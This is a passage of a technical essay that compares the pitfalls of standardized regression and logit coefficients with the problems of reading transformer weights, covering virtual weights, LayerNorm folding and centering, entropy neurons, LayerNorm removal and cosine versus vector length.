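Kim and Ferree (1981), in *Standardization in Causal Analysis*, argue that comparisons between groups go wrong because standardized coefficients implicitly measure every variable against a standard specific to each group, so a "unit" of tutoring is one hour in North and three hours in South. A researcher can instead standardize a variable explicitly, for example by dividing hours by 3 in every group, and report ordinary slopes. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients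 and correlations*, raised the objection in epidemiology, where researchers had been using these coefficients as measures of effect. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* also advises against using them to compare causal relationships across populations.

### Defenses and repairs

Standardized coefficients are useful for some questions, such as why scores vary in a particular place, because the answer depends on how much tutoring varies there. Differences in tutoring account for most of the differences in scores in South and half of them in North. In *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, Grace and Bollen (2005) trace this defense from Sewall Wright to the sociologist Lowell Hargens. Wright developed path analysis with standardized variables in 1921 and was still defending them in 1960. Hargens argued in 1976 that they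 suit theories about relative degrees of variation. King allows that SDs may be the natural unit for some psychological scales, but wants researchers to justify the choice for each variable.

Other statisticians kept a common scale but changed the unit. Johan Bring noticed in 1994 that the usual formula is inconsistent when predictors are correlated. The slope describes a change in one predictor with the others held fixed, but the SD includes variation that the predictor shares with the others. Bring's alternative uses only the remaining variation, so the SD is multiplied by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the predictor's variance that the other predictors account for.

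Multiplying each slope by the predictor's leftover SD instead of its ordinary SD can reverse a ranking. Suppose three predictors all have an SD of 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the third. If the first has a slope of 2 and the third a slope of 1, the ordinary SD ranks the first higher. But the first predictor's leftover SD is only √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44, so its scaled effect is 0.87, against 1 for the third. The teaching note *Which variables have the biggest effect?* uses Bring's article to show that ranking predictors by leftover SD gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their t-statistics (the slope divided by its estimated sampling error), which measure evidence for an effect rather than its importance.

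Gelman worries about measuring yes/no predictors in SDs. A variable that is 0 for half the sample and 1 for the other half has an SD of 0.5, so a one-SD change is half the difference between no and yes, and no two people differ by that amount. Dividing numerical predictors by two SDs and leaving yes/no predictors alone makes their slopes roughly comparable. In a regression of Americans' party identification, the raw slope was −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for each point on a scale of parents' party loyalty. Two SDs on the parents' scale is 3.4 points, so rescaling raised its slope to 1.66. Parents' party then had a larger effect than race, although both versions of the regression make identical predictions. Gelman recommends showing the rescaled slopes by default alongside the originals, and concedes that this doesn't solve the problems raised by Bring, King, or Greenland and colleagues.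 The method also works poorly for lopsided yes/no variables. If only 10 percent of cases are yes, two SDs come to 0.6, well short of the full difference of 1 between no and yes.

Baguley recommends keeping the original units wherever possible. Even on a makeshift five-point scale of agreement, a difference of 2 points could move someone from neutral to an extreme, whereas a difference of half an SD could be a fraction of a point or several points. Baguley makes exceptions for psychometrics and for standardizing as a first step in building a model.

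Grace and Bollen instead suggest choosing a "relevant range" for each variable and measuring what fraction of its own range the outcome moves when a predictor crosses its full range. Their example uses data on how much plant cover grew back after wildfires at 90 sites in California, with some correlations altered for the illustration. More severe fires reduced the cover, and higher elevation increased it.

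| Scale | Fire severity | Elevation, total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of cover per index point or meter | −7.32 | 0.050 |
| Percentage points of cover per index point or kilometer | −7.32 | 50 |
| SDs | −0.386 | 0.414 |
| Relevant ranges | −0.190 | 0.219 |

Measuring elevation in kilometers instead of meters reverses the order of the raw slopes. Elevation has a slightly larger effect when the slopes are standardized by either SDs or ranges, but Grace and Bollen found no statistically reliable difference between the range-based effects and called them roughly equivalent. They used ranges of 1,165 meters for elevation, 7 points for severity, and 0 to 270 percent for cover, which can exceed 100 percent because plants overlap. The researcher has to defend each range and the assumption that the relationship stays linear across it. That takes more work than dividing by an SD, but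 others can see the choice and dispute it.

### When nobody can see the scale

Logistic regression, the standard method for yes/no outcomes, has a scale problem even when nobody standardizes anything. It predicts the log-odds of a yes, or the logit, which is the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. One common derivation supposes that each person has a hidden propensity and says yes when it passes a threshold:

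propensity = a × predictor + s × noise

Doubling a, s and the threshold leaves every answer the same, so we cannot infer the propensity's scale from the answers. This rescaling is the statistical counterpart of a function-preserving reparameterization. By convention, the method fixes the variance of the noise at about 3.29, and the coefficient it estimates is a/s. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) therefore calls logit coefficients "inherently standardized" and compares the problem to the one that Kim and Ferree described.

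Allison's example is the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. Each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8 percent for men and 4 percent for women, and the difference was statistically significant. One explanation is that departments rewarded men more for the same work. Another is that women's careers depended more on things missing from the data, which would make s larger for women and shrink all their coefficients. Consistent with the second explanation, the women's coefficients were smaller for every predictor. When Allison allowed s to differ between the sexes, the estimate of s was 26 percent lower for men, and the difference in the effect of articles was no longer significant. This doesn't prove that departments treated men and women equally. The data can't separate a difference in s from a proportional difference in all the effects,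 so Allison had to assume that at least some effects were the same for both sexes.

The scale can also shift within one sample when a researcher adds a predictor. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, built artificial data in which intelligence and sex both affect whether students go to university but are uncorrelated with each other. The coefficient for intelligence was 0.80 alone and 0.99 after adding sex. In a linear regression, adding an uncorrelated predictor wouldn't change the slope. In this logistic regression, sex explains some of what had been noise, and because the method fixes the noise variance at 3.29, the coefficient for intelligence grows. Mood also simulated a predictor with a true coefficient of 1 and left an unrelated predictor out of the model. The average estimate was 0.95 when the omitted predictor's coefficient was 0.5, and 0.61 when it was 2.

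Williams and Jorgensen (2023), in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*, give a more extreme case, in which a coefficient rose from 2.17 to 4.50 after they added an uncorrelated predictor. The slope from a linear regression on the same data stayed at 0.48. The problem can be harder to see in real data. Using a survey of the 2008 US presidential election, they measured how much the association between being white and voting against Barack Obama weakened after they controlled for age, income and two political attitudes. The logit coefficient fell by only 8 percent, while the linear slope fell by 39 percent. The controls accounted for part of the association, but they also reduced the noise, which inflated the logit coefficient and nearly cancelled the drop.

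This problem doesn't affect comparisons within one logistic regression, because all the coefficients share the same s. To compare groups, Long and Mustillo (2021), in *Using Predictions and Marginal Effects to Compare Groups in Regression Models*, compute how much a predictor changes the probability of a yes, which doesn't depend on the scale of the propensity. *On group comparisons with logistic regression models* argues, however, that these worries are usually misplaced, and that the hidden scale matters only to someone who wants to know about the propensity. If the question is about the yes or no itself, the coefficient correctly describes the log-odds of a yes.

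### Squares and principal components

Squaring positive scores preserves their order but exaggerates the ratios between them. Del Giudice (2021), in *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, compares two predictors whose correlations with an outcome are 0.30 and 0.60. A one-SD change in the stronger predictor goes with twice as large a change in the outcome, but the predictors explain 9 and 36 percent of the variance, which makes the stronger one look four times as important. The distortion is worse when the ratio is larger. Behavioral geneticists might dismiss family environment when it explains 5 percent of the variance in a trait and genes explain 50 percent, but taking the square roots of these percentages reduces the ratio from 10 to about 3.2.

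Squared effect sizes are attractive because they can be added. Relative importance analysis divides the total explained variance among the predictors, but Del Giudice objects that this too can magnify small differences. The division is also partly arbitrary when predictors are correlated. In Grace and Bollen's data, fire severity, stand age and elevation together explained 32.6 percent of the variance, but their unique contributions added up to only 17.3 percent. The regression alone could not determine how to divide the remaining 15.3 points among the three predictors.

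Sometimes the squared quantity is the right one. Del Giudice's example is selective breeding, where the expected response is proportional to heritability, which is a share of variance. Squaring can also change how components rank when their scores are sums over several connections. A component with connections of 3 and 3 ranks above one with connections of 5 and 0 by the sum of the sizes (6 against 5), but below it by the sum of their squares (18 against 25). The Frobenius norm, which the composition score uses, sums squares.

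Principal component analysis also uses variance, finding the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The main direction therefore depends on the units. Suppose a group's heights have an SD of 10 centimeters, their weights have an SD of 10 kilograms, and the correlation is 0.5. Height and weight then contribute equally to the main direction, but if heights are recorded in meters, the main direction is almost entirely weight.

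| Unit of height | Main direction | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Millimeters | almost entirely height | 99.3% |
| Meters | almost entirely weight | 99.99% |
| SDs, with weight in SDs too | height and weight equally | 75% |

Standardizing removes the dependence on units but makes the result depend on the choice of axes. When height and weight are measured in SDs, their two principal components have variances of 1.5 and 0.5. Using those components as the axes and standardizing again would make both variances 1, and no direction would stand out. Height and weight are meaningful variables, which is a reason to keep them as the axes. The residual stream's coordinates can be rotated freely after folding, so dividing each one by its SD gives an answer that depends on an arbitrary basis. Dividing token vectors by their length also changes the components, because long vectors have more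 influence than short ones in an analysis of the raw vectors.

### From slopes to virtual weights

Ignoring normalization, the input to a feature in a later layer is a sum:

input = V₁a₁ + V₂a₂ + ... + everything else

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of earlier features and V₁ and V₂ are their virtual weights onto the later one. This has the same form as a regression equation.

| Regression | Weight-based readout |
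|---|---|
| Predictor | Activation of an earlier feature |
| Slope | Virtual weight |
| SD of the predictor | How strongly the earlier feature's activation varies across text |
| Change of units | Rescaling a feature |
| Comparison between groups | Comparison between layers or models |

Rescaling a feature changes its virtual weights just as changing units changes a slope. Multiplying each virtual weight by the SD of the feature's activation cancels the change. But the score then depends on the text used to measure the SD, just as the standardized coefficient for tutoring depended on the population. The SD for a legal-terms feature might be three times as large in court opinions as in news articles, which would triple its score even though the weights were the same.

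Statisticians often recommend reporting the raw slope, but that is harder to do here because a feature's activation has no natural unit like dollars or inches. The usual convention of unit-length decoder vectors makes virtual weights comparable in the sense that one unit of any feature's activation adds a vector of the same length to the residual stream. This is useful for comparing the effects of equal-sized additions, but a feature that usually activates at 50 adds a vector 100 times as long as one that usually activates at 0.5.

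SDs are also a poor unit for features that rarely activate. Suppose two features have the same virtual weight, and each has an activation of either 0 or 1. One is active on half of all tokens and the other on one token in a thousand. Their SDs are 0.5 and 0.032, so standardizing makes the rare feature's connection look 16 times weaker. Yet on the tokens where it is active, the rare feature contributes as much as the common one. This is an extreme case of Gelman's problem with lopsided variables. Grace and Bollen's relevant ranges suggest a better unit, the difference between a feature being off and being active at its typical strength.

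Unlike a regression slope, which would change with another sample, a virtual weight is a product of known numbers and has no sampling error. It therefore has no standard error or t-statistic, and the equivalence that Bring found between importance and evidence doesn't carry over. A researcher can still ask whether a virtual weight is larger than chance alignment would produce, but answering that requires a null distribution, not an estimate of sampling error. Rescaling the weights with activations measured on text reintroduces sampling error.

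A virtual weight also stays the same when someone considers another feature alongside it, unlike a regression slope, which changes because regression has to divide credit among correlated predictors. Mood's and Allison's difficulties don't apply either, because they come from estimating an unseen scale, whereas a language model's logits are exact outputs. Adding 1 to a single token's logit always multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Comparing two models is harder, because a model that has learned more about what determines the next token resembles Mood's regression after adding sex. Its logits may be more spread out, so a feature could have a larger effect on them in the better model even if it tracks the same thing in both.

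Virtual weights correspond only to direct effects. In Grace and Bollen's data, a site 100 meters higher had 5.0 percentage points more plant cover, of which 3.7 came directly from elevation and 1.3 came through younger stands and milder fires. An earlier feature can likewise affect a later one through the attention heads and MLPs in between, so a small virtual weight doesn't rule out a large total effect. The direct slope is also constant only until the later component rescales the residual stream or applies a nonlinear function.

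King's objection also applies to the composition score, which uses no data but divides by the norms of both heads' matrices. In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix can read at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions on the key side. Suppose the product W_QK · W_OV has a norm of 6, W_QK has a norm of 10 and W_OV has a norm of 5, for a score of 0.12. Now suppose the earlier head also writes strongly into dimensions that the later head doesn't read, which raises the norm of W_OV to 10. The product and the connection between the heads stay the same, but the score falls to 0.06. The score measures what share of the earlier head's output matches what the later head reads, while the numerator measures how much gets through.

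Kim and Ferree's complaint about group-specific standards also applies to comparisons between layers or models. WeightLens, for example, uses a cutoff of 4 SDs for the token lists of GPT-2 features. If two lists both average zero but have SDs of 1.5 and 2.5, a score of 8 passes in the first list but fails in the second. This is a sensible way to find what stands out within a list, but a layer with more scores above the cutoff doesn't necessarily have stronger connections, because the cutoff depends on each list's own SD.

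## How do LayerNorm and the centering of weights affect a readout?

The comparison between regression slopes and virtual weights left out normalization. In nearly every transformer, a LayerNorm or RMSNorm sits between the vector that one component writes and the vector that a later component uses to read it. LayerNorm does four things to a stream vector x:

1. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate.
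2. It divides the result by a scale, which is the standard deviation of the coordinates.
3. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.
4. It adds a learned shift to each coordinate.

As a formula, with the gains multiplying coordinate by coordinate:

LayerNorm(x) = gain × (x − mean) / scale + shift

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean or add a shift, and its scale is the root-mean-square of the coordinates. After training, the gains and shifts are constants and subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, so a researcher can move these three steps into neighboring weights without changing the model's predictions. The division has to stay because the scale differs from input to input.

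### Gains can reverse a token list

Suppose the step after the normalization multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias b. To fold in the gains, a researcher multiplies each column of W by the gain of the matching coordinate. To fold in the shift, the researcher adds W · shift to b, using the original W. The *further comments* page of TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for loading and inspecting language models, gives the full algebra. A developer argues there that it never makes sense to think of W and the gains as separate objects.

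An RMSNorm model with two dimensions shows why. A component writes (1, 2), and the final normalization has gains of 1 and 0.25.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Raw score | Vector after folding | Score after folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 0.25) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |

Token 1 gets two thirds of its raw score from the second coordinate, which the model shrinks to a quarter of its size before computing any logit. With the scale held fixed, increasing this component raises token 2's logit more than token 1's, so the ranking from the folded weights is correct. Cosines and dot products are both useful, but a list that ignores the gains is useful only when the gains are nearly equal. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* calls attributions from raw weights "different (wrong)".

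That warning has mattered more since April 2026. The library used to fold and center weights by default, but the new loader announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) leaves the raw weights alone unless the user asks for the old processing. Someone who repeats an older analysis with the new loader could get a different token list for that reason alone.

The gains belong with the reading matrix because a component usually has many readers. A neuron in the third layer of GPT-2 small has 19 normalizations downstream, each with its own gains, so folding them into the neuron's output vector would require 19 versions of that vector. Virtual weights should likewise be computed by folding the gains into the later component's reading vector before taking the dot product.

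The shift rarely affects a ranking. In the final LayerNorm, it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the text. No component produces this amount, so including it in a component's scores is a mistake, and it can reorder the component's list because the amount differs between tokens. This can happen when someone passes a component's vector through the whole final LayerNorm before multiplying by the unembedding.

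A constant shift in the keys doesn't change the attention weights. A constant shift in the values adds the same vector to the layer's output wherever the heads attend, because each head's attention weights sum to one. A constant shift in the queries does change the attention weights, because its dot product with the keys differs from one attended token to another.

### Centering coordinates and centering tokens

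Researchers use the word "centering" for two operations that have different effects on a list.

Centering a single vector subtracts the mean of its coordinates from each coordinate, which removes the part along the all-ones direction. Suppose a component writes (3, 0, 0) in a LayerNorm model with equal gains. If the readout vectors are (2, 1, 1) for token 1 and (1.5, 0, 0) for token 2, the raw scores are 6 and 4.5. Centering changes the component's vector to (2, −1, −1) and the scores to 2 and 3, which reverses the ranking. Much of token 1's raw score came from the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes.

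Centering the component's vector, the tokens' vectors, or both gives the same scores. But LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it applies the gains, so a researcher who centers the tokens' vectors has to fold the gains into them first.

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so this kind of centering would change the model. According to the documentation in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should turn centering off when folding an RMSNorm. In the earlier example with gains, centering the component's vector by mistake changes it from (1, 2) to (−0.5, 0.5). The folded scores become −0.375 and −1.25, which makes both scores negative and ranks token 1 first again.

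The second operation subtracts the average token's unembedding vector from every token's vector. As the three-token example showed, this can't reorder a signed list for one component. Unlike the first operation, it is safe with either normalization, because its safety depends only on the softmax.

### Dividing by the scale

At any one position in a text, LayerNorm's division scales every coordinate of the stream by the same positive number, so it can't reorder the tokens that a component promotes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) similarly proves that LayerNorm turns every fixed feature direction except the all-ones direction into another fixed direction, and that only the feature's strength along it depends on the input.

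Normalization can reorder a list of the tokens that most excite a neuron, because each token is a separate input with its own scale. Suppose a first-layer neuron has input weights (1, 0) and follows an RMSNorm with equal gains. Token A's embedding is (3, 4) and token B's is (2, 0), so their raw scores are 3 and 2. Dividing by the embeddings' root-mean-squares, 3.54 and 1.41, changes the scores to 0.85 and 1.41, which puts token B first.

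In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 in GPT-2 small between a token's frequency in a large collection of web text and the variance of its embedding's coordinates. Rare tokens tend to have larger variances, so a list ranked from raw embeddings tends to place them near the top or bottom. Applying LayerNorm directly to the token embeddings almost eliminated the differences in their lengths.

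| Step | Can a researcher fold it? | Can it reorder the tokens that one component promotes? | Can it reorder the tokens that excite one first-layer neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean coordinate (LayerNorm only) | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiply by the gains | yes | yes | yes |
| Add the shift (LayerNorm only) | yes | only if someone adds it to the component's scores | no |
| Divide by the scale | no | no | yes |
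| Subtract the mean unembedding vector | yes | no | does not apply |

The table applies to signed scores with the scale held fixed. But a component also helps set the scale, because its output is part of the vector being normalized. It can therefore affect every logit without favoring any token.

### Neurons that work through the scale

Suppose the final residual stream vector is (1, 1) in an RMSNorm model with equal gains. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for token A and (−1, 0) for token B. The root-mean-square of the stream is 1, so the logits are 1 and −1, and token A has a probability of 88 percent. A neuron then adds (0, 6) to the stream. Its dot product with both tokens' vectors is zero, so its token list is empty. But the stream is now (1, 7), and its root-mean-square is 5, which shrinks the logits to 0.2 and −0.2 and lowers token A's probability to 60 percent.

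Trained models contain neurons like this. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 medium that were almost always active and had very long output vectors, but whose token distributions were unusually close to uniform. They guessed that these neurons acted as a kind of regularization. Later researchers called them entropy neurons, after the measure of how uncertain a prediction is.

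In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the effect of entropy neurons depends on the final LayerNorm's scale. They picked six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from the last layer of GPT-2 small. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm scale frozen at its original value. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

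GPT-2 small's unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 perpendicular directions to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, so they lengthen the residual stream vector with little direct effect on the logits.

One of these neurons is most active when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. On the second pass, the model became much more confident and the neuron's activation rose. Capping the activation at its average from the first pass cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent, and by up to 20 percent on phrases that repeat in ordinary web text. The neuron works as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

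A reader of this neuron's token list would have concluded that it does almost nothing, but a different readout of the weights gives a clue to its effect. Stolfo and colleagues computed the share of each neuron's output vector that lies in directions the unembedding nearly ignores. The neurons with the largest shares acted mostly through the LayerNorm scale.

The normalization scale accounted for about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes activations, encourages these neurons. Of two 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had an unembedding that came closer to ignoring its weakest directions. This evidence comes from a single pair of models and concerns the ignored directions,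 not the neurons themselves.

### A scale that depends on position

At the first attention layer, the residual stream is just the token embedding plus, in GPT-2, a learned position vector, so a researcher can compute LayerNorm's scale exactly for any token and position without running the model. Kamoda and colleagues used this to study detokenization, the process by which early layers join fragments such as "sap" and "iens" into a word.

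Folding everything possible into the QK matrices splits each attention score into six terms. Four terms pair the current token or its position with the earlier token or its position, and are divided by the LayerNorm scales at both positions. The other two come from the query bias and are divided only by the earlier position's scale.

The term that pairs the two tokens showed which heads join word fragments. With "iens" as the current token, head 7 gave its highest scores in the vocabulary to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues then compared every token's ranking with counts of two-token sequences in web text, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while head 1, which gives high scores to copies of the current token, averaged 0.40.

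The position terms favor nearby tokens. They predicted the average attention from position 500 in real text fairly well for head 7 but badly for head 1, because the token term is much larger in head 1.

LayerNorm's scale matters at the first position, where the position vector has an exceptionally high variance and the scale is therefore large. The position terms there are negative before the division, so dividing by a large scale brings them closer to zero and raises them relative to other negative scores. For example, if two positions both score −20 before the division, and the first has a scale of 4 while the other has a scale of 1, their scores become −5 and −20. The softmax then gives the first position nearly all the attention.

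Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an if-then condition: if the attended token is the first one, amplify the attention to it. They suggest that this makes the first token an attention sink, which absorbs attention not needed elsewhere. In longer contexts, the terms that favor nearby tokens become larger than this effect. This account is an interpretation of the weights, and they don't test it by changing the variance. Their results do show that a readout of attention scores would have missed the first position's advantage if it had left out the scale.

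### Taking LayerNorm out

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tested whether GPT-2 small could do without LayerNorm's division by replacing the scale with a constant, its average over some sample text. This worked when the scale was replaced in one place at a time, with a little more training after each step, but replacing it everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair. The first position and the end-of-text token temporarily needed a separate constant because the scale there tends to be much larger than elsewhere. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

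The finished model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, it scored 29.5 percent and the copy scored 30.0. Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05, about the size of the gap on a second dataset, is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

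*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered test set, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, and more training didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered set, the largest model's average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). A few sequences caused nearly all of the increase in the average, apparently because the model was extremely confident and wrong.

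*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) suggests that the method also works beyond the original GPT-2 models. It reports removing all 25 normalizations from a model about the size of GPT-2 small that uses a different attention function. The loss rose by only 0.009, though the extra training during the removal may have offset some of the increase.

In a model without the division, all of the former LayerNorm folds into the weights. Baroni and colleagues used this to check direct logit attribution, the closest counterpart of a token list for a model running on text. Direct logit attribution divides a component's output by the model's LayerNorm scale on that text, then multiplies by the unembedding. The component's true direct effect also includes its effect on the scale. To measure the true effect, they subtracted the component's output from the final residual stream, let the final LayerNorm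 recompute the scale, and compared the logits.

| GPT-2 small | Average error, as a share of the average true effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Same extra training, with LayerNorm | 58% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% |

The figures are averages over all attention heads on 1,000 sequences. The zero follows from the algebra, so it only confirms that the removal worked. The 49 percent is the informative figure, but it is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. It also concerns the logit of the correct next token, not its probability, so some of the error may be a shift common to all tokens, which wouldn't affect the predictions.

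An error this large makes sense because deleting a head's output usually changes the length of the stream, and the normalization then rescales everything the other components wrote. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a post about the work, noted that the final LayerNorm contributes to self-repair, in which the rest of a model partly compensates for a deleted component.

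Baroni and colleagues also found that removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one internal activation for another, and many people had blamed LayerNorm for the errors in these estimates.

### Nuisance or computation?

Interpretability researchers have complained about LayerNorm for years; Heimersheim quotes one group's "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm". People disagree about whether the division by the standard deviation does anything worth studying. The gains and the centering aren't in dispute, because they can be folded exactly into the adjacent weights.

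In *further comments*, a TransformerLens developer suspects that the division mostly keeps the numbers stable and isn't used for computation, but adds, "I could easily be wrong!" The developer advises treating the scale as a constant unless the circuit under study makes up a good fraction of the stream's length. Heimersheim similarly argues from the successful removal of LayerNorm that treating the scale as fixed, a common practice, probably doesn't hide important behavior.

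Katz and Belinkov suggested in 2023 that LayerNorm acts as a semantic filter. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts and projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary before and after the first LayerNorm in a block. Function words such as "the", "a" and "not" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" gained the most.

That finding is weaker evidence than it seems that the division matters. The projection passes each vector through the final LayerNorm, which removes any overall change in length. If the first LayerNorm only centered the stream and divided it by its scale, the two projections would be practically identical. The difference must therefore come from the gains and the shift, and the division affects only the size of the shift relative to the rest of the vector. The finding is good evidence that the gains affect a token list,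 which supports folding them. It is also unclear what the second projection means, because the output of the first LayerNorm goes to the block's query, key and value matrices and never directly to the unembedding.

The entropy neurons are much better evidence that the division computes something, and results from models without LayerNorm support this. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium and in the version without LayerNorm. Fixing these neurons' activations at their average raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.03. The disabled neurons probably don't account for all of this. Ordinary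 fine-tuning had already weakened them, and Baroni and colleagues think the size of the change suggests other causes as well.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Heimersheim and Baroni showed that a model can learn to work without the division. That doesn't tell us whether the original model uses it, because the extra training may teach the model to do the same job another way. Attention sinks are a likely example. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's stream vector grows to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between about 300 and 500 without it. Yet most of the sinks remained without the larger scale, as the share of heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention on the first token fell only from 55 to 45 percent.

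The final normalization also seems to have a role that the others lack. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually replaced the division in normalization with a constant while training small models on simple stories. Replacing it in every normalization except the final one raised the loss by about 0.7 to 1.5 percent. When they replaced it in the final one too, the logits grew rapidly unless they added a penalty to hold the residual stream's length near a target.

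Making the last stream vector longer scales up all the logits, unless a final normalization removes the effect of its length. Once the correct token is ahead, larger logits lower the loss, so training keeps increasing them.

Folding the gains and centering correctly is enough for most token lists. The main exception is the list for a last-layer neuron with a long output vector and token scores near zero. That list probably misses most of what the neuron does, and a researcher can measure how much it misses by running the model with and without the final LayerNorm scale frozen.

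## Should the length of a vector count, or only its direction?

The final normalization evens out the lengths of residual stream vectors but does not change the tokens' unembedding vectors. Doubling a token's unembedding vector therefore doubles that token's logit in every context, so a score for a component's effect on the logits should keep the lengths of the unembedding vectors.

On the input side, the model divides each embedding by its length before the first attention layer reads it. Cosine therefore ranks tokens in the same order as a first-layer head does, if we ignore position vectors and the researcher has folded in the gains and, for LayerNorm, centered the vectors. An embedding's length still matters in later layers, because the same update turns a longer vector less. If a component adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to an embedding, the residual stream turns by 45 degrees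 when the embedding has length 1, but by only 27 degrees when it has length 2.

The usual argument for cosine similarity is that without it, tokens with long unembedding vectors appear at the top or bottom of many components' token lists, as glitch tokens do in GPT-2 small. If the length of a token's vector mostly reflects how often the token appeared in training, those lists depend more on the tokens than on the components.

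### Length and token frequency

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, tokens the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer unembedding vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which frequent tokens similarly had shorter embeddings than rare ones. Recent work on other models has found a more complicated pattern.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a single matrix for embedding and unembedding and one with two separate matrices. After 10,000 training steps, the separate input embeddings had lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0, close to their initial lengths. The separate output vectors and the shared vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, beyond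 which length fell with frequency. The shared matrix also resembled the separate output matrix more than the separate input matrix (average cosine 0.72 versus 0.53 after a linear alignment). GPT-2 also shares its matrix, so the lengths of its embeddings may have more to do with predicting tokens than with representing them as input.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found that vector length rose similarly with token frequency in four current open models, up to a turning point that differed between models. They inverted the curve to estimate how often each model had seen the 256 single-byte tokens. Thirteen of these bytes can never occur in valid text, and in all four models exactly those 13 still had the length of an untrained row (about 0.23 in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.93 for a typical token). For the other bytes, the estimates agreed with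 counts from public text to within a factor of 4 in Qwen3.8-27B and about 12 percent in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Length was a less reliable guide to frequency in the two models whose curves turned earlier.

When vector length rises and then falls with token frequency, the overall correlation can be positive or negative, depending on where most of the vocabulary lies. This may be part of why GPT-2 looks different. A short vector can also belong either to a very common token or to one the model never saw, so no single correction for frequency will work across models. Dividing by length can even make a list worse. In Qwen3.8-27B, it would raise an untrained row's score about fourfold relative to a typical row's.

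Cosine similarity doesn't remove the effect of token frequency, because frequency also affects a vector's direction. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that frequent tokens in Pythia-12b tend to have higher unembedding values in the few last-layer dimensions that take extreme values, so those extreme values favor frequent tokens. Kamoda and colleagues could still recover frequency from GPT-2 small's embeddings after LayerNorm had made their lengths nearly equal. One term in head 7's attention scores, which depends only on the attended token, had a rank correlation of −0.68 with that token's frequency.

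A vector's direction also depends on its training history. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that only the embeddings of the 100 or so most common words completely lost their correlation with their random starting values. The cosine between two rare words' embeddings may therefore partly reflect their random initialization.

### Same predictions, different cosines

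Cosines can also be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models that give every user and item a vector. The dot product of a user's vector with an item's vector predicts how much the user will like the item. Developers often reuse the item vectors, taking the cosine between them to find similar items.

Suppose there are two users and two items. User 1 should get scores of 4 and 2 for the items, and user 2 should get 2 and 4. All four rows below give exactly these predictions. User 2's vector is user 1's with the sign of the second coordinate flipped.

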